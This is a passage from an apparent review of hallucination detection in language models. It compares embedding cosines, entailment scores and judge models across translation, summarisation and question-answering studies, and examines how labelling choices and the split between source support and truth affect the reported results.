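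A high similarity between a true and a false answer doesn't rule out such a signal. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.91 between answers that differ only in the key fact, using Marín's main embedding model, and concludes that the model does not separate them. But a cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24°, so by the triangle inequality the two answers' angles to the question can differ by up to 24°. Even a small difference is enough for ranking if it usually has the same sign.

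Results change again when the answer is compared with a reference text instead of the question. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took passages averaging 116 words and had a language model write two versions of each. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The other kept the facts but changed the style, and averaged 574 words. An embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the false near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. The average cosine with the original was 0.992 for the near-copy and 0.827 for the restyled version. Both wording and length favour the false version in this test, whereas the two answers in the capitals test share their wording. The percentage therefore applies to cases where style and facts conflict, and does not measure how often embeddings place false text closer in general.

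Adeola then trained the model on 66,610 similar examples to place the true version closer. The trained model did so in 29.37% of the test cases, up from 0.42%, but still placed the false version closer more than twice as often. Training also made the model worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its cosines and experts' ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from 0.21 to 0.02. A good summary leaves out most of its source, and the training had made the model penalise missing facts as well as altered ones.

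## Agreement with human and model judges

A constructed error has a known label, but it may not resemble the errors models make on their own. Researchers can instead collect outputs from a model doing its normal task and have people or a judge model label them. Against these labels, embedding similarity did best in machine translation, where a bad translation is sometimes unrelated to the source sentence.

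### Translations detached from the source

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English system on two-thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and studied its translations of the rest. Earlier work had put the hallucination rate in such settings at 0.2–2%. A random sample would have contained few hallucinations, so they chose translations that at least one of several detection methods rated as suspicious. Professional translators labelled 3,415 of them: 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations.

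In their scheme, a translation is a hallucination if it is detached from the source. The system translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which they class as fully detached. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, which is strongly but not fully detached. They also count translations that repeat the same words over and over. A mistranslated name or date doesn't count, because it is still a translation of that part of the source, though a wrong one. By the same reasoning, turning "324 m" into "350 m" would be an ordinary error.

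Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used these labels to test similarity scores in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. One score was the cosine similarity between the LaBSE embeddings of the source and its translation. LaBSE is a model that embeds sentences from many languages in the same space. Precision in the table is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

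| Score | Evidence used | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUROC, fully detached | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE cosine | source | 0.917 | 26% | 0.985 | 70% |
| Entailment in both directions | source | 0.909 | 24% | 0.987 | 60% |
| LASER cosine | source | 0.794 | 14% | 0.912 | 21% |
| Share of the output traceable to the source (ALTI) | translation model's internal states | 0.849 | 13% | 0.987 | 67% |
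| Average log-probability | translation model's confidence | 0.830 | 14% | 0.935 | 31% |
| COMET, a trained quality score | reference translation | 0.834 | 19% | 0.877 | 13% |
| chrF, overlap of characters | reference translation | 0.754 | 14% | 0.896 | 17% |

LaBSE detected fully detached translations very well, but when it had to catch all kinds of hallucination, about three-quarters of the translations it flagged were not hallucinations. Precision could be lower in everyday use, because hallucinations are rarer there, or higher, because most correct translations would look less suspicious than the ones in this set.

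A similarity score is well suited to detecting detachment because detachment changes what the whole sentence is about, while a wrong number changes one word. But the remark about friendly staff still concerns a hotel, so a loose match of topics might have missed it. LaBSE's training helps because it rewards the model for ranking the true translation of a sentence above other sentences, so a low cosine suggests that two sentences are not translations of each other. Dale and colleagues attribute the weaker results of LASER, another embedding model, to training that ranks translations less explicitly. Both models largely missed the ordinary errors, so the 0.985 depends on a definition that excludes the errors embeddings handle worst.

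The entailment score multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. A translation that drops half the source does not imply all of it, so the score also flagged many incomplete translations. None of the scores in the table measures factual accuracy, since a faithful translation repeats any mistake in the source.

The results for German didn't all carry over to other languages. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, had professional translators label the output of the translation model NLLB-200 in 18 directions. They scored each detector by the share of differently labelled pairs it ranked in the right order of severity, which equals the AUROC when there are only two labels. For languages with plenty of training text, such as German and Spanish, the best detectors averaged 0.89, and LaBSE did well. For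 directions involving Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, the best average was 0.79, and the entailment score fell almost to chance level. An entailment model can hardly compare two sentences if it was trained on little text in one of the languages. *The Illusion of Progress* cites a 2024 multilingual comparison by Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer in which word overlap proved unreliable compared with entailment.

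BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts similarity from multilingual sentence embeddings, matched the best detectors in the well-resourced translation directions and beat them in the others. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses it to find hallucinated translations by language models. BLASER rates each pair of sentences from 1 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent, and translations that score low enough become examples of what the language model should avoid.

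### Embedding entries in a 2024 competition

*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations in short machine-written translations, paraphrases and definitions of words. Five annotators judged each test item, and the majority decided its label. In one of the two tracks, teams knew which model had written each text.

In the competition, hallucination covered more than output detached from its source. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2024), in *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024*, give an example in which the French for "I polished up the floor and furniture" was translated as "I've got the floor and the furniture". All three of its annotators called it a hallucination, although only the verb is wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues would probably have called it an ordinary error.

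The entries that used embeddings mostly compared the output with a reference. Bendahman and colleagues used the reference for translations and definitions, and the source sentence for paraphrases. They flagged an output if the cosine similarity fell below a threshold they chose on labelled development data. Iordanidou, Maslaris and Arampatzis (2024), in *DUTh at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, compared the output with the expected text and passed the similarity to a group of classifiers. *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (2024) also describes using LaBSE to compute the cosine similarity between output and reference.

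| System | Accuracy, writing model known | Accuracy, writing model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 81% | 85% |
| Bendahman and colleagues, Sentence-T5 cosine | 78% | 78% |
| Iordanidou and colleagues, T5 similarity | 76% | 74% |
| Organisers' baseline, a prompted Mistral model | 75% | 70% |

The cosine did better than the organisers' judge model, and Bendahman and colleagues got only 52–68% from their own prompts to Llama 2 and Mistral. Those judges were small models from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The texts also suited embeddings because they were only one or two short sentences long, so a single wrong word made up a larger part of the text than it would in a paragraph.

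The best threshold again varied with the embedding model, from 0.75 to 0.90. LaBSE had been the best similarity score for detached translations, but it reached only 74% in both tracks when Iordanidou and colleagues used it. The lower figure has no single explanation, because the tasks, labels and comparison texts all differed, but near-misses such as the polished floor are harder to detect with cosine similarity than a sentence about something else.

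### Descriptions of people, tools and papers

Unlike a detached translation, an invented biography of a real researcher can stay on topic. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other named things. Each question included a name and a short description, such as a professor of mathematics at MIT working on a certain kind of equation. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received a reference profile and counted the entity as recognised only if the response stated a specific true fact that the question hadn't already revealed.

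Li and Shi also computed the cosine similarity between each response and the reference profile. Excluding responses in which the model said it did not know, the average was 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not. They report that the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still uses the vocabulary of the right field, partly because the question supplied the field.

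Besides fabrications, the 0.80 group contains vague answers and answers that repeat the question's description, which may be true. How well a cosine would separate the groups depends on their spread as well as their averages. If both groups followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.04, the AUROC would be about 0.92, and with 0.08 it would be about 0.76. Even with the smaller spread, a threshold that caught 95% of the unrecognised responses would wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

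To test the judge, Li and Shi invented people and artefacts, wrote reference profiles for them and put them through the same procedure. The judge credited at most 2% of responses about invented people and artefacts, and 6% for invented papers, whose titles allow lucky guesses. This suggests that the judge rarely rewards fabrication, but it doesn't measure how often the judge overlooks real knowledge. Judges from three model families produced the same ranking, although GPT-5.1 was stricter.

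### Six kinds of score on the same labels

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six kinds of score on four datasets. The scores included word overlap, BERTScore, UniEval, Q² and Critic. UniEval is a model trained to rate text, Q² generates questions from a response and checks whether the supplied text leads to the same answers, and Critic is an entailment model trained on conversations. The comparison also included a judge model and an ensemble of five of the scores. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

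Their study covers 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. These models answered questions from TruthfulQA and continued conversations from FaithDial, and their outputs were scored only automatically. The comparison with "human" labels uses two other datasets, Begin and HaluEval. In Begin, people labelled replies that older models, such as GPT-2 and T5, wrote in conversations about a supplied text. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, so they aren't errors from ordinary use.

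The table reports weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses, weighted by the number of responses in each class. "Flag everything" is the score for calling every response a hallucination, calculated from the share of hallucinations in each set. BERTScore here compares the response with the supplied text.

| Test set | Flag everything | BERTScore | Q² | Critic | GPT-4o-mini judge | Ensemble |
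|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, film conversations (CMU) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HaluEval, conversations | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

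The judge has the highest average and no very low score, which supports Kulkarni and colleagues' conclusion that it was the most reliable. But on TopicalChat it did worse than flagging every response would. About 82% of the responses in that set are hallucinations, so recognising the good ones adds little to a detector's score.

BERTScore reached 0.74 on TopicalChat by flagging all but one of the 3,805 responses, with its threshold set to maximise the weighted F1. UniEval's consistency score and the ensemble also flagged all but one. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where only about 61% of responses are hallucinations, flagging almost every response gave BERTScore 0.47. Kulkarni and colleagues also gave the continuous scores an advantage by choosing their thresholds on the same data used to test them.

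Critic did well on Begin, which resembles its training data, but scored about as well as random labels on HaluEval. Q² did better on HaluEval than on Begin. Its score of 0.87 on HaluEval's questions is hard to interpret, because word count alone separates the true answers from the false ones.

The scores agreed only weakly with each other. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. If two scores both matched the labels closely, they would also match each other, so a weak correlation means at least one is inaccurate. High agreement is weaker evidence that both are accurate. UniEval and BERTScore gave the same correct verdict on more than 80% of the responses in two Begin sets, but only because both flagged nearly every response and most were bad.

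Abstention also affected scores on the unlabelled datasets, where Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer. These models scored low on BERTScore because a refusal doesn't resemble the supplied text or a correct answer, but they scored high with Critic and the judge because a refusal contains nothing false. A developer comparing Gemma with another model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which score they used.

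### When word overlap supplies the labels

Many tests of hallucination detectors use no human labels. Researchers instead compare each answer with a reference using ROUGE-L and label it a hallucination if the score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* examines how this labeling affects the results, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to more than 11,000 questions from three datasets.

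For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813". A model replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. One of the 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the ROUGE-L score is 0.15, and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, an answer of k words that contains it once scores 2/(k + 1), so every correct answer of six or more words falls below the 0.3 threshold. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is labeled correct.

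Mistral often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. On the Natural Questions dataset, a GPT-4o-mini judge with access to the references accepted 39.0% of Mistral's answers, while ROUGE accepted 7.8%. ROUGE therefore labeled most of them "hallucination", and its labels depended heavily on answer length.

A detector that responds to length will score well on such labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for models given no example answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model's words were under its own predictions, and EigenScore measures how much its internal states vary across repeated answers.

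| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

On ROUGE labels, answer length beat all three of the more elaborate detectors for both models. On the judge's labels, it lost most of its advantage. EigenScore also fell, as expected given its correlation with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), while semantic entropy changed least. The largest drop that the paper highlights is in perplexity's score for Mistral on Natural Questions, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, but it divides the drop by the final value. Relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%.

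Answer length still detected errors moderately well under the judge's labels when the prompt included five example answers. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. A new detector therefore needs to outperform answer length before researchers can credit it with recognising errors.

Keeping the same reference but replacing ROUGE with BERTScore, which uses embeddings, or SummaC, which uses entailment, did not solve the problem. With no example answers in the prompt, both ranked answers less accurately than ROUGE. ROUGE's AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's, compared with 0.769 and 0.730 for BERTScore and 0.782 and 0.778 for SummaC. Much of the disagreement with the judge seems to come from the fixed cut-off of 0.3, which counts a long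 correct answer as an error even when it ranks above most of the false ones.

### How far to trust the labels

*The Illusion of Progress* supports its choice of judge with ratings of 200 Mistral answers by three human annotators, whose Cohen's kappa was 0.799. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance. If half the answers are wrong, e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.8 means that two annotators disagree on about one answer in ten, even though the answers are short and the annotators have a reference.

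The judge and ROUGE each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations that the annotators found, but the judge's precision was 73.6% and ROUGE's was 40.1%. The selection favoured cases in which the two disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. The sample must still have included many answers on which they agreed, although an appendix says that they disagreed on all 200. If they had always disagreed, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and their shares would add up to 100%.

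FaithBench also selects summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. This shows that current methods miss real errors in summaries, but a detector would do better on a random sample, which also contains easy cases.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* found that newer judges have not removed the uncertainty for longer answers. SHROOM made use of annotator disagreement by also requiring teams to predict what share of annotators would call an item a hallucination. In the two tracks, the rank correlation between predictions and the actual shares was 0.60 and 0.64 for the Sentence-T5 cosine, and 0.70 and 0.77 for the best entries.

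A consistent label can also combine different faults. *The Illusion of Progress* counts every refusal as a hallucination. With example answers in the prompt, Llama declined 692 of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 924 of 4,150 from SQuAD. About a fifth of the answers in each set are therefore labelled hallucinations although they state nothing false, and a detector could gain accuracy by recognising refusals. SHROOM likewise gives the same label to a translation that departs from its source and to a wrong definition of a word, which is closer to a false statement about the world.

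The judge that Kulkarni and colleagues used has a similar problem. It chooses among five descriptions of a response, and the response counts as a hallucination if it either conflicts with the comparison text or agrees with the text but adds to it. For a conversation about a supplied passage, the rule against additions is a reasonable test of source support. But Kulkarni and colleagues also apply it to TruthfulQA, where the comparison text is a list of correct answers. If that list contained only "330 m", then under the judge's instructions "The Eiffel Tower is 330 m tall and stands in Paris" would count as a hallucination, although both claims are true.

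## Outputs labelled for both kinds of error

Researchers who label the same outputs for both source support and truth can count how often the two labels differ, as they do for "324 m" and "330 m" in the Eiffel Tower example. The earliest systematic labels of this kind come from research on news summaries.

### Unsupported but true summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that uses the journalist's introductory sentence as each article's reference summary. Four systems each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article. Three trained annotators marked any words in each summary that the article did not support. In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the summaries with marked words were true. In the table, a summary counts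 as unsupported if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, and as true if all three in the second round judged it true.

| System | Unsupported | Unsupported but true | True share of unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network) | 75.3% | 2.6% | 3% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 78.5% | 5.4% | 7% |
| TranS2S (transformer, no pretraining) | 79.3% | 4.6% | 6% |
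| BertS2S (pretrained transformer) | 73.1% | 7.8% | 11% |

Roughly nine in ten unsupported summaries were therefore false, or at least failed to convince all three annotators. Yet the journalists' sentences contained unsupported words just as often, at 76.9%. Journalists add background they know, and Maynez and colleagues left their sentences out of the second round because they were presumably true. If so, checking only for source support could hardly have distinguished the journalists' sentences from the machines'.

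The counts depend on the rules for labelling. Annotators marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries, but all three marked the same word in only about 1,530. A single false detail is also enough to make a whole summary false. Maynez and colleagues dropped one system before the annotation, and one of its summaries mentioned the 2016 London mayoral election and "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". The article doesn't give the year, but it is correct. The summary still counts as false because there is no such MP.

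Maynez and colleagues did not check whether fully supported summaries were true, and they told annotators to treat anything that contradicted the article as false. Given the outdated passage about the tower, annotators following these rules would accept "324 m" without checking it and mark "330 m" as false. This matters little when the news reports are accurate, but the study could not identify output that was supported by the article but false.

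Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 individual entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, in 800 XSum summaries generated by BART, a pretrained model. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked each entity against the article and, if the article didn't support it, searched for it online.

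| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article doesn't support the title and first name, but they are true and useful to the reader. Of the 862 entities that came from outside the articles, 51% were true. The real share could be higher because Cao and colleagues counted unverifiable entities as false.

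This 51% is higher than the 3–11% that Maynez and colleagues found partly because it counts entities, while theirs counts whole summaries. If a summary has two unsupported entities, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, both are true only a quarter of the time. Maynez and colleagues also required unanimity, counted unsupported words of every kind and tested different systems. Neither figure is a general rate at which unsupported content is true.

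These labels also show that a method that measures source support well can be much less accurate on truth. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that uses three features of each entity in a summary: the probability that a language model would fill in the entity given only the rest of the summary, the probability when the model is also given the article, and whether the entity appears in the article. It labels each entity by comparison with the 20 most similar labelled examples. Its accuracy was 93.1% on source support and 91.0% on truth. A simple check of word overlap with the article was almost as accurate on support, at 92.9%, but reached only 81.3% on truth.

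The automatic scores Maynez and colleagues tested also tracked support better than truth. An entailment score had a rank correlation with the annotators' labels of 0.43 for support and 0.26 for truth. For BERTScore, which compared the summary with the journalist's sentence, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.12.

### Correct answers from irrelevant contexts

A model needs an article to summarize it, but can often answer a question from memory. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. Their system searched the reference site Radiopaedia for evidence on every answer option and compiled a report, which the models received along with the question. A radiologist judged whether each report was relevant and whether each answer was correct.

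On average, the models answered 37.4% of all 104 questions correctly despite an irrelevant context, and 9.2% incorrectly despite a relevant one. The radiologist rated the context relevant for 48 questions and irrelevant for 56, so the models were right about 80% of the time with a relevant context and 69% with an irrelevant one.

| Model | Correct with relevant context | Correct with irrelevant context |
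|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 44% | 39% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 64% |
| o3 | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 84% |
| Average of 25 models | 80% | 69% |

The difference is small partly because the test of relevance was strict. A report passed only if it contained nothing incorrect or off topic, so one with the decisive evidence and a single stray remark would fail, even though a model could still use the evidence.

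The models could also answer many of the questions without retrieval. They got 67% of all questions right and 68% of the 48 with relevant contexts, which implies about 66% of the other 56. The irrelevant reports raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 13 for the relevant ones. Guessing also helps, since a random choice among four options would be right a quarter of the time.

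An answer in this study can therefore be correct without being grounded in the context, even when the context is relevant, because a model that knows the diagnosis can ignore the report. A wrong answer can also be consistent with a relevant report, since the report may be accurate and on topic but lack the information needed to answer the question. Wind and colleagues call all wrong answers with relevant contexts hallucinations. Their figures compare the quality of the context with the truth of the answer and do not measure whether the context supports the answer.

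### Separate counts for each error

In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models the files of 118 real deaths with the experts' conclusions removed. Two forensic experts then recorded which of six types of hallucination each model's report contained. The table covers three of these types and gives the number of reports containing each.

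| Model | Factual error | Fabricated information | Irrelevant or nonsensical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 11 | 13 |

Fu and colleagues report rates of 24.8–31.9% for factual errors and 9.4–18.9% for irrelevant output. These percentages imply a denominator of about 85 cases. With 118 cases, the same counts would give 17.8–22.9% for factual errors and 6.8–13.6% for irrelevant output.

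The models rank in the same order on factual errors and irrelevant output, except that Gemini and GPT-4o swap places. The two models differ by only one report on factual errors and three on irrelevant output, so the swap could easily be chance. The ranking on fabrication differs more from the ranking on factual errors, since DeepSeek-R1 had the second-fewest factual errors and the most fabrications.

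The definitions are better evidence than the rankings that these are distinct faults. Fu and colleagues' example of irrelevant output is a discussion of duties during medical treatment in a case where the person died at the scene. That discussion could be entirely true. Their example of a factual error is an organ weight that differs from the actual one. If the file gives the weight, the error is also a failure of source support, because the file is then both the input and the standard of truth. Fabricated information, such as a toxicology test the file doesn't mention, also lacks source support and is usually false.

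For the *HalluScore* benchmark, Alansari and Luqman (2026) put 827 questions in Arabic to 17 models and had people label every answer for both kinds of error. The benchmark is unrelated to a composite formula of the same name. An answer that contradicted verified knowledge was a factual hallucination, and one that misinterpreted the question was a faithfulness hallucination. The models received no passage, so "faithfulness" here is closer to topical relevance than to source support. Abstentions and cautious answers did not count as hallucinations.

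Factual hallucination was far more common than faithfulness hallucination. Factual rates ranged from 25.2% for GPT-5 to 85.0% for Noon, a model built for Arabic, while faithfulness rates ranged from 0.7% to 13.3%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the questions were meant to be hard. Alansari and Luqman discarded questions from their initial pool if two or fewer models hallucinated on them, then wrote 500 more aimed at the weaknesses they had seen.

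Across the 17 models, those that made more of one error usually made more of the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 between the two published rates. But GPT-5 and Qwen3 235B each misread the question in 0.7% of cases, or about six answers, while their factual error rates were 25.2% and 59.5%.

A correlation across models also doesn't show that the two errors occur in the same answers. Noon's rates correspond to about 703 false answers and 110 misread questions out of 827. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to all 110 misreadings, since the two counts add up to only 813. If the errors were independent, about 94 answers would have both. Only a table that cross-tabulates the two labels for each answer could show the actual overlap.

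Alansari and Luqman also recorded answers that were correct but had false details added, which a single label would hide. They report rates of 0.00–0.04% for these, but 0.04% of 827 answers is about a third of one answer. The figures are probably proportions rather than percentages, which would put the highest rate at about 4%.

### Judges that confuse truth with support

People can label support and truth separately, but a judge model's own knowledge can interfere when the model checks a text against a document. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this with 1,336 constructed summaries. They started from correct summaries of news articles and added a description to a name in some of them. In a summary that mentions Belfast, the addition might be "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true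 but not in the article, or "a city in America", which is false. The judge had to say whether a summary had no hallucination, a true addition or a false one.

| Method | F1, averaged over the three classes |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.32 |
| Separate scores for support and truth, best combination | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o with a plain instruction | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, checking the article and then retrieving further evidence | 0.50 |

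True additions were the main difficulty. Qi, Cao and colleagues examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made on them when prompted to reason step by step. In 19, it reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as part of the article. In nine, it called the addition false for lack of evidence. The remaining two were reasoning errors, such as identifying the unsupported content and then labelling the summary faithful.

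Retrieving evidence from the article and then from a knowledge base corrected 11 of the 19 missed additions. The retrieved evidence gives the judge something besides memory to compare the claim with. Retrieval improved accuracy on true additions but reduced it on the other two classes.

The scores come from 2024 models, and current judges may do better. The additions all follow one pattern, a description after a name, and models usually err in other ways. Since Qi, Cao and colleagues assumed that every news article was correct, they had no class for summaries that were supported but false. The test still shows a weakness in using a judge to measure source support. The judge may pass a claim that matches its background knowledge even when the document doesn't contain it.

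### When reducing one error reduces the other

Separate labels also help researchers work out when support and truth should rise together. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) split models' answers to 76 questions into atomic claims and labelled each for both properties. A model with web search assigned the first labels, and people reviewed every claim labelled false or unverifiable because only about 40% of those labels were right. For one of the models tested, the review raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%.

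Fadeeva and colleagues write the probability that a claim is true as

P(true) = f × a + (1 − f) × b,

where f is the probability that the retrieved text supports the claim, a is the probability that a supported claim is true, and b is the probability that an unsupported claim is true. Their detector estimates a from the model's behaviour with the retrieved text in its input. For long answers, it estimates b from the probability the model gives the claim once the retrieved text has been removed.

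The formula also shows which way the two properties are correlated. If support and truth each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, their covariance is

f × a − f × P(true) = f(1 − f)(a − b).

This is positive when supported claims are true more often than unsupported ones, and negative when they are true less often. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.5, raising the supported share from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the true share from 0.77 to 0.86. If a is only 0.3 because the retrieved text is badly out of date, the same change lowers the true share from 0.38 to 0.34. These figures assume that a and b stay fixed, but a real method may change them too.

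Following an accurate article more closely can reduce both kinds of error, as it did in Maynez and colleagues' study. For each article, they used an entailment model to choose among the four systems' summaries. Compared with always using BertS2S, this raised the share of fully supported summaries from 26.9% to 31.5%, and the share that were supported or true from 34.7% to 38.6%. The second measure assumes that supported summaries are true.

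In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that aim to make a model state what it already knows more accurately, without teaching it new facts. ITI and TruthX adjust the model's internal states, while DoLa and ICD compare two sets of predictions and favour words that one set rates much higher than the other. To test adherence to the context, Bi and colleagues supplied false statements and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they told the model that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the US is German. They asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen, and the expected answer was German.

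The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The TruthfulQA figure is the share of questions on which the model picked the single best answer from a list. The last column gives the share of answers that followed the false context when the prompt included three worked examples.

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Followed the false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
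| DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 62.4% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 26.7% |

TruthX gained most on TruthfulQA and lost most on adherence to the context. ITI lost adherence without improving either truth score. DoLa did worse on both truth scores shown, though it improved on another TruthfulQA measure. The largest fall in adherence, from 82.5% to 26.5%, came with TruthX when the prompt included ten examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. This is a relative drop of 67.9%, although the abstract gives 69.7%. The paper reports most other declines in percentage points, so the accuracies themselves are easier to compare.

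Part of this conflict follows from the test's design. The expected answers are false, so a model that always told the truth would score close to 0, and a lower score can mean that a method is working as its developers intended. The result is worrying when the context is right and the model's memory is out of date. If a model remembers 324 m and the passage correctly gives 330 m, a method that strengthens memory makes "324 m" more likely, and that answer is both unsupported and false. Bi and colleagues explained this by showing that all the methods lowered the probability of words that expressed the context's new information and raised the probability of words from the model's memory.

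*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for controlling how much 11 models rely on context, using contexts that were relevant, in conflict with the model's memory, or irrelevant. Most methods struggled to do well on all three, and many looked better on simple synthetic conflicts than on realistic material. This limits how far the results on false statements about television shows apply to ordinary retrieval. The scoring measures how models use the context, not whether their answers are true. With an irrelevant context, a model succeeds if it repeats the answer it gave without any context, even if that answer is wrong.

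Making a model rely more on the context can also make it misread the context. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that one such method, COIECD, reduced the errors it targeted by 8.6% on average but raised misinterpretations of the context by as much as 12.8%. The paper's own method, which compares the model's knowledge with the context fact by fact, reduced the first kind of error by 6.8% and misinterpretations by 1.6%. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, though the reduction in misinterpretations is small.

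Chen, Wang and Hu (*SFAD*, September 2026) tested several methods on Qwen3-14B. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model's predictions with and without the context and strengthens whatever the context made more likely. AdaCAD is a later variant of CAD. SFAD uses a small model trained to follow the context, and intervenes when the small model is confident and disagrees with the large one. The table shows how consistent XSum summaries are with their articles, scored automatically by AlignScore, and exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA questions.

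| Method | Consistency of summaries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 53.9% |
| CAD | 84.3 | 41.4% |
| AdaCAD | 85.8 | 82.1% |
| SFAD | 87.4 | 85.1% |

CAD shows the trade-off, but AdaCAD and SFAD improved both figures. The two columns come from different tasks, so they don't show that the same outputs became both better supported and more often true. The gains also depend on the context being right, as SFAD's correction formula makes clear. If z is the large model's score for a word and s is the small model's, the corrected score is

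z + λ × max(s − z, 0),

where λ, between 0 and 1, grows with the confidence and disagreement described above. Only words that the small model finds plausible get the correction. Suppose the large model gives "330" a score of 5 and "324" a score of 3, while the small model, following the 2020 passage, gives them 2 and 6. With λ = 1, "324" rises to 6 and "330" stays at 5, so the output changes from true but unsupported to supported but false.

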